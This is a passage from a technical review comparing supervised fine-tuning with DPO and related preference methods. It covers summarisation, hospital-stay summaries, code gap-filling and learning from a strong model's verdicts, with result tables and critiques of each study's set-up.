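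Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B-Instruct, a smaller Google model. Training on C1 labels barely changed its average score, from 0.447 to 0.448, while training on C4 labels raised it to 0.514. The model scored low partly because it sometimes just repeated a single word when given a long document.

### SFT against DPO

For SFT, Song and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on five kinds of target. One was each document's human-written summary. For the other four, they used the C4 scores to pick the machine-written summary that was best overall, most faithful, most complete or most concise. The average below covers the three qualities that the judge scored. Abstractiveness is the share of words and short phrases in a summary that do not appear in the document, so a low figure means a lot of copying.

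| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| SFT, human-written | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.645 | 0.516 |
| SFT, best overall | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.672 | 0.588 |
| SFT, most faithful | 0.903 | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.559 |
| SFT, most complete | 0.871 | 0.597 | 0.511 | 0.660 | 0.594 |
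| SFT, most concise | 0.874 | 0.483 | 0.632 | 0.663 | 0.488 |
| DPO, C4 pairs | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

DPO beat every SFT model on every measure, except that the model that imitated human-written summaries was slightly more concise. That model was also much less faithful than it was before training.

The size of DPO's lead depends on whether abstractiveness is counted. Song and colleagues include it in their average, arguing that copying sentences makes a summary less coherent. By that measure, SFT on the best summaries raised the score only from 0.648 to 0.651, while DPO reached 0.723. On just the three qualities the judge was asked to score, SFT achieved about two-fifths of DPO's improvement.

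The labels mattered as much as the method. SFT with C4 scores reached 0.672, slightly above DPO with C2 or C3 scores and level with an untrained Llama3-70B-Instruct, which is almost ten times larger. (The grader used the C4 procedure, which gives any model trained on C4 scores an advantage.)

Song and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs that they selected for a single quality. Setting these models beside the matching SFT models shows how differently the two methods respond to the same scores:

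| Quality selected for | Its score before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.864 | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| Completeness | 0.583 | 0.597 | 0.640 |
| Conciseness | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.892 |

DPO improved the selected quality two to four times as much as SFT did, as expected from the theory. Its larger effect can also harm other qualities. DPO for completeness made summaries less faithful (0.846) and slightly less concise (0.438), whereas SFT for completeness improved both. When the aim was conciseness, both methods reduced completeness by about the same amount, although DPO improved conciseness far more.

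### Does one summary per document explain the gap?

Song and colleagues attribute the copying to SFT's use of a single reference summary for each document. They argue that DPO benefits from training on several possible summaries.

The five SFT models give some reason to doubt this. All of them had one target per document, yet their abstractiveness ranges from 0.488 to 0.594, so the choice of target clearly matters. A simpler possible explanation is that SFT learned to copy because its targets contained copied text. A sentence copied from the document is almost certain to be faithful, which helps a summary containing such sentences get selected. SFT then imitates everything about the selected summary, including the copying. DPO learns from the differences between two summaries, so it learns nothing about copying when both copy to a similar extent. Measuring the abstractiveness of the targets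 would be an easy way to check this explanation.

The amount of training also differed, since DPO ran for twice as many steps, with 32 examples per step in both cases. Fortunately, Song and colleagues also trained DPO on smaller sets and shortened the runs to suit, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Training data | Steps | Passes through the data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, up to 14,000 best summaries | 3,000 | 7 | 0.672 |
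| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 3,000 | 19 | 0.702 |
| DPO, 13,000 pairs | 3,000 | 7 | 0.707 |
| DPO, 23,000 pairs | 3,000 | 4 | 0.717 |
| DPO, 46,000 pairs | 4,000 | 3 | 0.730 |
| DPO, 92,000 pairs | 6,000 | 2 | 0.735 |

The DPO run with 13,000 pairs used slightly fewer training examples than SFT, averaging less than one pair per document, and the same number of steps. It still scored 0.707, keeping more than half of the full DPO model's lead over SFT. Even 5,000 pairs were enough to beat SFT. Variety and longer training may account for the rest of the full model's lead, but they can't account for the whole lead.

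Even in the matched run, DPO used a lower learning rate than SFT, an 80% threshold for its chosen summaries and a rejected summary in every example. Training SFT on the chosen summaries from the 92,000 pairs would separate the effect of the rejected summaries from that of the filter and the variety, but none of the five SFT models was trained this way.

Another result suggests that the rejected summaries matter. Song and colleagues tried KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation), which learns from individual answers marked as good or bad and doesn't need pairs. On the C4 data, KTO averaged 0.730, almost the same as DPO and well above SFT. Like DPO, it learned from bad summaries as well as good ones. However, its faithfulness dropped to 0.809 while its conciseness rose to 0.788, so it would be a poor choice where accuracy matters.

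Bad examples did not help when the summariser learned from them only through a reward model. Song and colleagues tested this with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward model based on Llama3-8B-Instruct and trained on the 92,000 pairs. The reward model's scores correlated with the 70B judge's at 0.781. After 30,000 steps, five times as many as DPO, the PPO model averaged 0.619, which is lower than before training. Song and colleagues suspect that the small reward model was too inaccurate. DPO avoided this source of error because it learned directly from the large judge's verdicts.

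### Who graded the summaries

The C4 judge was also the main evaluator, so training could teach a model the judge's odd preferences and thereby inflate its scores. This could happen with both SFT and DPO, but the effect would probably be larger for DPO, which moves the model further towards what the judge favours.

Song and colleagues checked these results with GPT-4o and with human graders. Using the same grading procedure, GPT-4o gave an average score of 0.610 before training and 0.702 after DPO with C4 labels, a gain of 0.092 compared with 0.103 from the original grader. The gain in faithfulness fell more, from 0.067 with the original grader to 0.037 with GPT-4o. The human graders found an overall gain of 0.105 and a gain in faithfulness of 0.078, but their sample was small, with ten documents from each source and three annotators per task.

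DPO therefore improved the summaries, as judged both by people and by another company's model. But neither check included any of the SFT models, so FeedSum's only evidence that DPO beats SFT comes from a grader that also supplied the labels.

### Earlier results on Reddit posts

Older experiments on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected also favour learning from pairs. But most took their preference labels from people, or from a model trained to predict human preferences, rather than from a general-purpose AI judge.

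When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with a baseline called Preferred-FT, which is SFT on only the chosen outputs. They started every method from a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Preferred-FT was not significantly better than the model it started from.

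This is roughly what the theory in the previous section would predict, because the summaries in the pairs came from a model trained much like the starting model, so the data were close to on-policy.

However, GPT-4 may have exaggerated DPO's advantage over SFT. Rafailov and colleagues compared several models with the same PPO model and asked both people and GPT-4 to choose the better summary. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time and the original SFT model's 43% of the time, a difference of 15 points. GPT-4, with the prompt used for the main results, preferred them 54% and 32% of the time, a difference of 22 points. The human figures come from fewer than 400 responses.

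A best-of-n test on the same posts came from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*. They used T5-large, a model with 770 million weights, again fine-tuned first on human-written summaries. It wrote eight candidate summaries of each post. A larger model, trained on the human comparisons, then ranked them in a knockout tournament. Further SFT used the winner as its target. The alternative was a pairwise loss that predates DPO:

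$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y_w \mid x) + \log P(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero once the log-probability of the chosen summary exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin $\delta$, so widening the gap further does not reduce the loss. The second term is ordinary imitation, which keeps the model near its starting point without a reference model. In one version, the imitation target was the best of the eight candidates, so the model trained on the same targets as the SFT model, with the comparisons between candidates added.

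| Training after the first round of SFT | Average length in words | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 45% |
| SFT on the summaries that people preferred | 31.2 | 52% |
| SFT on the best of eight | 28.3 | 65% |
| Best of eight as the target, plus pairwise loss | 37.5 | 86% |

These win rates come from the same ranking model that selected the candidates, so Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also showed people four summaries of each of 100 posts. The pairwise model's summary was the favourite 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those of the two SFT models 5% each. These percentages make the difference look bigger than the raters thought it was, because a summary that is always slightly better would win every vote. On a scale of 1 to 5, the raters gave the pairwise model an average of 3.82 and the best-of-eight SFT model 3.32.

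The pairwise model's summaries were also about a third longer, and raters may have preferred them only for the extra detail. When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, the pairwise model still had higher ratings.

The order of these results fits the theory well. Imitating the preferred summary of a pair helped a little, and imitating the best of eight helped more. Adding comparisons while keeping the same imitation targets helped further. Increasing the pool from eight candidates to 64 did not help, at least with the pairwise loss, where the win rate stayed at 86%.

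Lee and colleagues started with an SFT model trained on human-written Reddit summaries. Reinforcement learning with AI labels produced summaries that people preferred to that model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the labels came from people. This shows how much AI judgments can add to an SFT model. Because the SFT model had never seen the AI judge's choices, the experiment doesn't show what SFT could have done with the same judgments, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI preferences beat SFT.

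Lee and colleagues' results contrast with those for C1. When they replaced the large judge with one the same size as the model in training, the judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78% to 63%, but the trained model's win rate over SFT fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In FeedSum, a small judge brought no improvement according to the AI grader and made the summaries less faithful. The two findings need not conflict, because Lee and colleagues asked people which summary was better overall, and the human graders in FeedSum also gave the C1 model a higher average score than the untrained model, despite its extra factual errors.

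### Newer studies of factual accuracy

Recent work on summaries has concentrated on factual errors, often using DPO to correct a model that has already been through SFT. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that summarises recordings. SFT and training on a teacher's feedback improved it considerably but left it prone to repeating phrases and inventing details. GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A final round of DPO, using only the pairs with a clear winner, reduced the invented details.

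In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested whether DPO's advantage depends on model size. They built the preference pairs without a judge, using the dataset's reference summary as the chosen one and a copy with inserted errors, such as false names, as the rejected one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and used GPT-4o to measure the share of statements in each summary that the source supported.

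| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO no longer leads at three billion weights, where SFT also scored slightly higher for completeness and relevance. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation helps small models more than large ones. But their larger models had little room to improve on this measure, since the largest scored 0.95 before any training.

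FeedSum suggests that a model's gain from DPO depends more on its room for improvement than on its size. DPO with C4 labels raised the average score of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 0.108, slightly more than that of the 8B model. The larger model's faithfulness rose only from 0.931 to 0.950, while its conciseness rose from 0.487 to 0.754. If chosen and rejected summaries differ only in inserted errors, a model that seldom makes such errors has little to learn from those pairs.

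Even for the smallest model, DPO's lead depended on how Lakara and colleagues made the rejected summaries. Replacing facts and adding a small amount of unsupported material gave the 0.77 in the table. Other methods gave 0.71 to 0.74, which is no real improvement on SFT. Lakara and colleagues suspect that heavier rewriting lets the model tell the two summaries apart by style and ignore the errors.

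Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, also kept the two summaries in a pair as similar as possible. They had each model write two summaries of a document using search procedures that give closely related texts. They then scored both summaries on two inexpensive automatic measures of factual accuracy and kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

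In FeedSum, DPO raised BART's score on AlignScore, a separate automatic measure of factual accuracy, from 61.9 to 86.6. BART was one of the older models in the pool and had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries of news articles. Llama-3.2-3B started at 86.1 and gained only 2.6 points.

BART did better when the two summaries in a pair were similar. When Ye and colleagues paired a careful summary with a randomly sampled one, which shared far fewer words with it, the score reached only 72.0. This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who found that chosen answers lose more probability when the two answers in a pair are similar. One possible explanation is that the displacement is mostly harmless here, because the probability may move to summaries that differ by only a few words and have the facts right. Ye and colleagues report no collapse in any of their models, but they did not track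 where the probability went.

The DPO summaries were more accurate than those of the SFT baseline, but they usually did worse on overall quality. Ye and colleagues used a small version of GPT-4o to compare the summaries, taking into account how informative and readable they were. Across four models and two datasets, the DPO summaries won more than half the time in only one of eight comparisons, with a win rate of 51.4%. In the other seven, their win rate was between 39% and 47%. The SFT summaries contained more detail, and the DPO models had learned to leave out details that they might get wrong.

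The baselines, BART and GPT-J, were trained on human-written summaries rather than on outputs selected by a judge, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods on equal data. It does show how much the result depends on the evaluator. The labels were based only on accuracy, and an evaluator that also favours detail preferred the models trained without those labels.

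## Factual errors in clinical summaries and code

FeedSum did not train any SFT model on the chosen summaries from its DPO pairs, so it was unclear how much the rejected summaries contributed. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison on other tasks and got opposite results. In the first, which trained a model to summarise hospital stays, SFT on the chosen summaries barely changed the error rate, while DPO cut it sharply. In the second, which trained models to fill gaps in code, SFT improved the models a great deal, while DPO usually left them worse than before training.

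### Summaries of hospital stays

A discharge summary includes a short account of the patient's stay, called the brief hospital course. VERI-DPO, a method from March 2026, trains a model to write this account without making things up. The paper gives the example of a summary that mentions coronary bypass surgery when the procedure notes record no such operation.

They worked with intensive care records from 100 patients. Each prompt gives a series of excerpts from one patient's record, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight candidate summaries per prompt. The judge is a verifier, another model with eight billion weights. It takes one claim at a time (roughly a sentence), looks up related excerpts in the patient's record and answers with a single letter: A for supported, B for not supported or C for not addressed. If $\ell_A$, $\ell_B$ and $\ell_C$ are its scores for the three letters, a B counts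 as a high-confidence flag when

$$\ell_B - \max(\ell_A, \ell_C) > 0.8$$

When building the pairs, the developers also lowered $\ell_B$ by 0.34 so that the verifier would flag fewer claims.

A utility score combines the verdicts on all of a summary's claims into one number and includes incentives for length and coverage. Two summaries form a pair only if the chosen one has better overall support and a similar number of checkable claims. This gave 1,513 pairs. The condition on the number of claims matters because the easiest way to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims. On average, the chosen summaries had 0.3 more claims than the rejected ones with the incentives for length and coverage, and 1.6 fewer without them.

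Only about 29% of the verifier's high-confidence flags were right, so it was unreliable on single claims. The preference pairs are more reliable, because each one depends on many claims, and DPO only needs the order within pairs to be right most of the time. Rejected summaries averaged 4.3 flags and chosen ones 0.4. If 29% of flags are right and the mistakes are independent, a summary with four flags has a 75% chance of containing at least one real error ($1 - 0.71^4$), and the average rejected summary has about one more real error among its flags than the average chosen one.

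In practice, the verifier's mistakes are not independent. If it fails to find one surgical note, it may flag every sentence about the operation. Choosing pairs with a large gap also favours those where the gap is wider by luck. Still, the verifier does much better than chance. When the developers paired summaries at random, the two sides differed by only 0.1 flags.

For the SFT baseline, they trained the same model on the 1,513 chosen summaries and discarded the rejected ones. On 48 development prompts, the share of unsupported claims was 10.41% before training, 11.81% after SFT and 1.63% after DPO. The results on 120 test prompts, from patients not used in training, also include a model with no extra training that wrote eight summaries and kept the one the verifier scored highest:

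| Model | Unsupported claims, training verifier | Unsupported claims, GPT-4o | Valid summaries | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 11.6% | 76.7% | 1,855 |
| SFT on chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 64.2% | 1,865 |
| Best of eight, no training | 3.4% | 8.3% | 85.0% | 1,900 |
| DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 82.5% | 2,159 |

SFT seemed to reduce accuracy slightly on the development prompts and increase it slightly on the test prompts, so it probably had no real effect on accuracy. However, it produced fewer valid summaries on both sets. A summary is invalid if it is too short, has too few claims, repeats itself or contains remarks about the task. DPO's summaries were longer and contained more supported claims, so the model was not avoiding errors by leaving information out.

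DPO removed 82% of the unsupported claims according to the verifier that labelled its training pairs, but only 45% according to GPT-4o. Some of the difference is probably because DPO learned the verifier's quirks. The two judges also had different evidence, since GPT-4o received only the excerpts in the prompt while the verifier searched the patient's record. Both ranked the four models in the same order.

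SFT's failure is odd because its targets were good. The verifier counted an average of 0.4 unsupported claims in the chosen summaries and 1.9 in the SFT model's test summaries. A model that had learned to reproduce its targets would have come much closer to 0.4. Training seems to have barely moved the model's summaries towards the targets. Gui and colleagues found much the same with SFT on the best of eight answers.

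The learning rate may be partly to blame. For both methods, the developers trained an adapter (a small set of added weights) at a learning rate of 0.00001. Lakara and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for adapters of the same rank. For DPO, the developers also searched over beta and the number of passes through the data, and picked the best setting on the development prompts. At a beta of 0.05, the rate of unsupported claims was 8.3% after one pass, 2.8% after two and 1.6% after three. A similar search for SFT would have made the comparison fairer.

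SFT may also work poorly here even when well tuned. The model wrote the chosen summaries itself, so it was already likely to produce most of the text in each target. The few words that make a claim true or false contribute little to the SFT loss. DPO compares two summaries of the same excerpts, which cancels much of what they share.

Two researchers in the field also compared summaries from the DPO model and the untrained model, without knowing which was which. In 100 comparisons of factual accuracy, they preferred the DPO model's summary 56 times and the untrained model's 18 times. They did not assess the SFT model. Without further training, the DPO model also made fewer unsupported claims about 1,000 patients from another dataset, though the total number of claims was almost the same. Repeated runs with different random seeds showed that the gains came from the verifier's choice of pairs.

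### Filling gaps in code

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, studied small models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such a model receives the code before and after a gap and writes the missing piece, a task called fill-in-the-middle. Its errors often look natural. In one example, according to the documentation, a counter should return 1 on the first call, and the code adds 1 before returning the number. The untrained model starts the counter at 1, so the first call returns 2.

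The data came from about 400,000 gaps in public code in eight programming languages. The chosen completion was the original developer's code. An OpenAI model (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) created the rejected one by introducing an invented method name, an invented parameter, an undefined variable or a fictitious import. Erfanian and colleagues selected 100,000 pairs, balanced by language and type of error. No judge compared the completions, because the rejected one was wrong by design.

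The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, with three methods. SFT used only the chosen completions, while DPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation) also used the rejected ones. ORPO adds a pairwise term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model. The main test was Delulu, a set of 1,950 code gaps with the same four types of error. The table gives the percentage of completions that exactly matched the original code, on Delulu and on parts of two general tests, HumanEval-Infilling and SAFIM.

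| Test | Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| Delulu | 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| HumanEval, several lines | 3 billion | 27.1 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval, several lines | 7 billion | 16.1 | 22.9 | 3.4 | 23.7 |
| HumanEval, random span | 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval, random span | 7 billion | 34.6 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 46.5 |
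| SAFIM, control flow | 3 billion | 34.7 | 36.4 | 14.0 | 34.3 |
| SAFIM, control flow | 7 billion | 4.8 | 39.2 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

DPO collapsed on Delulu, but Erfanian and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe it as collapsing everywhere. The smaller DPO model had the best score on random spans, and the larger one beat the untrained model on control flow. The SFT targets were mostly a single line long, and the smaller SFT model learned to write short completions even where the gap needed several lines.

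They attribute SFT's success partly to the difficulty of the planted errors. This is hard to accept, because SFT does not train on the rejected completions, which contain the errors. Its targets were ordinary pieces of real code, and the main run did not select examples by difficulty. A separate experiment did, measuring difficulty by how many of three AI judges mistook the planted error for correct code. With 5,000 training examples, the model scored 37.7 on Delulu when trained on the hardest group and 32.7 when trained on the easiest. With about 16,600 examples per group, the difference fell to less than a point, so difficulty probably explains little at 100,000 examples.

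Their other explanation is that this task depends on stopping at the right place. A completion that continues past the gap is wrong even if it starts correctly. Every SFT target ends at the edge of the gap, so every example teaches the model to stop there. In DPO, both the chosen and rejected completions end there. Training makes stopping more likely after the chosen text and less likely after nearly identical rejected text, so the two effects should largely cancel, and DPO would teach the model almost nothing about when to stop.

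Erfanian and colleagues tested how much this mattered by cutting every completion to the number of lines in the correct one. On Delulu, this raised the larger DPO model's score only from 24.2 to 25.8, still 36 points behind SFT. A more forgiving measure, the similarity between the completion and the original code on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.62. The untrained model reached 0.77 after the same cut. DPO's completions therefore had plenty of surplus text, but what was left was also further from the right answer. (Cutting whole lines cannot remove surplus text within the last line, so the test understates the stopping problem somewhat.)

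Likelihood displacement could account for the rest. The two completions in a pair often differ by one name, and Razin and colleagues found that probability fell most in pairs with similar answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other work that reached the same conclusion. It also notes that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. When code completion is scored by exact match, each gap has only one correct answer.

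According to *Rethinking DPO*, the logarithm in the loss makes this worse by giving the rejected answer too much influence. Lowering a rejected answer's probability from 2% to 0.02% widens the gap between the two answers as much as raising the chosen answer's from 1% to 100%. Any probability that both answers lost could have gone to completions that run on too long, but this is a guess because Erfanian and colleagues did not report how the probabilities changed.

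ORPO's results are consistent with this, though. ORPO used the same rejected completions as DPO and scored about as well as SFT, which suggests that rejected completions do no harm if an imitation term keeps the probability of the chosen completion from falling. They also helped little, adding at most one point on Delulu.

Near-identical pairs can be more useful, as in *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to extract information from text into structured records. The correct and incorrect records in a pair often differed by only a few tokens, such as one label. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues argue that DPO spreads its updates over brackets and field names unrelated to the error, and that correct but unfamiliar labels can lose probability even as the gap between the records widens. Their method adds an imitation term only for tokens in the correct record that the model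 is unsure about. On scientific text, it improved on SFT by a relative 11.6% on measures of labels and links, and it beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. Unlike Erfanian and colleagues, they based 60% of their pairs on mistakes their own SFT model had made.

The code study may also not have tested DPO fairly. Erfanian and colleagues completed 31 SFT runs, most of them for other experiments, but only four with DPO or ORPO, and they report no beta or separate settings for DPO. Their SFT results were also erratic. The larger model scored 18.7 on Delulu after SFT on 5,000 examples and 26.9 after 20,000, far below the untrained model's 42.9, but 61.7 after 50,000. DPO's score of 24.2 falls between the two low SFT scores. With so few DPO runs, it is hard to tell whether the method or the set-up caused its low score.

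### Labels from several weak metrics

VERI-DPO shows that a verifier can judge single claims poorly and still produce useful preference pairs when its verdicts are combined. Ye and colleagues instead filtered out the pairs on which their two weak measures of accuracy disagreed. One measure compares the meaning of each summary sentence with the document's sentences, and the other estimates whether the document logically implies the summary.

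Ye and colleagues tested this filter with four models, two datasets and two ways of generating pairs. It improved accuracy, as measured by AlignScore, in 11 of the 16 cases. The largest gain was for BART on news, from 78.5 to 86.6. The filter lowered the score in the other five cases, which included all four with BART and GPT-J on Reddit posts. They suggest that contradictory labels add noise to training, but discarding about 30% of the pairs evidently can lower accuracy too.

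The choice of label made a much bigger difference than the filter. An earlier method assumed that beam search, which keeps several partial summaries as it writes, always gives a more accurate summary than taking the most likely word at each step. DPO with labels from this rule reduced BART's AlignScore on news from 61.9 to 36.3. With labels from the two measures, and with the filter removing pairs on which they disagreed, DPO raised it to 86.1. The pairs came from the same two search procedures in both cases, so DPO can do very badly or very well on similar summaries, depending on how reliable the labels are.

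Labels that reward something other than accuracy can also increase errors. Reinforcement learning on general human preferences lowered BART's score on Reddit posts from 84.9 to 73.1, while training on accuracy labels raised it to 94.2. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO increased Qwen2-7B's rate of invented information from 18.2% to 23.8%, and attributes this to preferences for fluent and confident answers whether or not they were true. A version of DPO that takes factual accuracy into account cut the rate for Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%.

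These results do not resolve the conflict between the findings of VERI-DPO and the code study, because Ye and colleagues never trained a model on only their chosen summaries. They trained their SFT baselines for BART and GPT-J on human-written references, and for Llama and DeepSeek they used the released models without further training on summaries.

### Why the two results might differ

The most obvious difference is who wrote the chosen answers. In VERI-DPO, the model being trained wrote them, so it had little to learn from imitating them. The code models learned from code written by real developers, which gave SFT both better content and a clear example of where to stop. Learning where to stop could explain up to 6 points of the larger model's 19-point gain on Delulu, since cutting the untrained model's completions to the right number of lines raised its score from 42.9 to 48.8.

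Human-written targets may explain why SFT did well, but not why DPO failed. DPO did not collapse when Lakara and colleagues paired reference answers with planted errors. They used a fairly high beta of 0.5 and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on separate validation data. Either precaution might have prevented a collapse. Summaries also allow more variation than code, because a summary can be accurate in many wordings.

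The evaluation may matter for the same reason. VERI-DPO's judges checked each claim against evidence, regardless of phrasing. The main code scores required an exact match, so any shift in probability from the original code to an equally good alternative counted against the model. This can't explain all of the damage, since DPO's completions also became less similar to the original code, but it could make the damage look worse.

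The errors were also distributed differently. A rejected hospital summary had about four flagged claims spread over a long text, and the chosen summary differed from it in many places. In the code pairs, the error was often a single name in a short completion. If similarity between the chosen and rejected outputs causes displacement, the code pairs were at greater risk. But similarity can't be the whole cause, since DPO worked well on BART's closely matched summaries. Both summaries in those pairs were among BART's own most likely outputs, whereas the code models had written neither completion in their pairs.

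Finally, the studies trained on different amounts of data (1,513 pairs and 100,000), and in each the winning method got more attention. Neither study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A first experiment could sample several completions for each gap from the code model, label them by whether they match the original, and train the model with each method. SFT would then have to learn from the model's own successes, as it did in VERI-DPO, while the task and the scoring stayed the same.

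## Copying a strong model or learning from its verdicts

The SFT models in the code study had good text to copy because real developers had written it. Sharma and colleagues argue that the quality of the copied text also explains much of the progress that researchers had credited to AI feedback. In their experiments, training a smaller model on GPT-4's answers helped at least as much as training it on GPT-4's preferences.

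### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The usual recipe for open models was to fine-tune on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model.
2. Adding GPT-4's preferences gives a much better model than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone.
3. SFT on GPT-4's own answers, without any preferences, gives a model that is as good or better.
4. When GPT-4 writes the SFT answers and also judges the pairs, its preferences add little or nothing.

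Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains came almost entirely from using a judge that was stronger than the teacher. The mismatch was partly an accident of timing. Popular imitation datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the newer preference datasets had labels from GPT-4. They also had a more general reason to doubt the recipe, which is that language models are often better at writing a good answer than at recognising one. (Nor are verdicts necessarily cheaper to produce than answers.)

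Later accounts tend to shorten the argument. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), for example, summarises it as a claim that many gains may come from using a much stronger judge. This summary omits the role of the teacher. Sharma and colleagues think a strong judge's preferences are of little use to a model that has already imitated an equally strong teacher.

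### The experiments

The prompts were about 46,000 single questions and requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The DPO arm used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for pairs of a teacher's answer and a student's. The trained models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The test was AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The judge used the same instructions to label the training pairs and to grade the test.

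With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO added more than 10 percentage points to the win rate of most models. Mistral 7B gained 14.4 points, while Llama 7B gained far less. SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the DPO version of every model.

Sharma and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with PPO on Mistral 7B. The reward model predicted GPT-4's choice in 84% of held-out pairs, but the best PPO run gained only 3.4 points. They suspect that their limited computing budget was part of the reason. They report that SFT on GPT-4's answers scored roughly 20 points higher than PPO, which also puts it several points above DPO.

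Claude gave similar results when it replaced GPT-4 as teacher, judge and evaluator. SFT on Claude's answers did at least as well as SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO on Claude's preferences. The evidence for the fourth step is weaker with Claude than with GPT-4, because only Llama 7B went through the full procedure with Claude both writing the SFT answers and judging the pairs. Llama 7B had also gained unusually little from GPT-4's preferences.

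Even with GPT-4, the experiment behind the fourth step tests preferences only narrowly. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a much weaker model, and GPT-4 chose between them. It presumably chose its own answer nearly every time, so its labels would have added almost nothing to knowing which model wrote each answer. The result is good evidence that training on such pairs is no better than imitation, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4's verdicts on two answers of similar quality, where a judge's choice adds information.

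The tuning also favoured SFT slightly. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT, but trained every DPO model with the same learning rate and a beta of 0.05.

### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's preferences, perhaps because its own answers made poor training pairs, or perhaps because the model could not learn much from any pairs. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on the pairs made for Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on those made for Llama 7B. The table gives the win rates after DPO.

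| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Mistral 7B finished 23.5 points ahead of Llama 7B with either set of preference pairs. Switching pairs changed each model's score by only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, since every score had a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Sharma and colleagues infer that the limit lies in the model being trained, perhaps in how it represents text internally. This is their hypothesis for why other models gained so little from preference optimisation after SFT on GPT-4's answers.

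The table supports a weaker conclusion than it first appears to, partly because it shows only final scores and Mistral 7B was already ahead before DPO. Given its gain of 14.4 points, Mistral 7B started at about 57%, well above Llama 7B's final score. The swap also changed less of the data than the column headings imply. Under the standard procedure, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in every pair, so only the other answer changed. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Llama 7B was held back mainly by the quality of its own answers.

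### A toy problem with 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues use a bandit to show how copying a strong model can work better than learning from its verdicts. A bandit is a simplified problem in which a model chooses one action from a fixed list and receives a reward for it. Their bandit has 100 actions, numbered from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student chooses ones around the 40th.

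For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices, which is enough to learn the teacher's probabilities over only 100 actions almost exactly. For preference optimisation, the student samples 500,000 pairs of its own choices, and the true reward determines the winner of each pair. Sharma and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry reward to these comparisons and calculate DPO's ideal model at a beta of 0.1, which multiplies the student's probabilities by the same exponential factor as before.

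They calculate this model directly, so poor training cannot explain a poor result. The model was much better than the original student. It was also more consistent than the SFT model but had a lower average reward.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve centred on action 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward rises by 0.02 from each action to the next. Multiplying a bell curve by a steady exponential moves its centre and leaves its width the same. The new centre is

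$$40 + \frac{0.02 \times 10^2}{0.1} = 60$$

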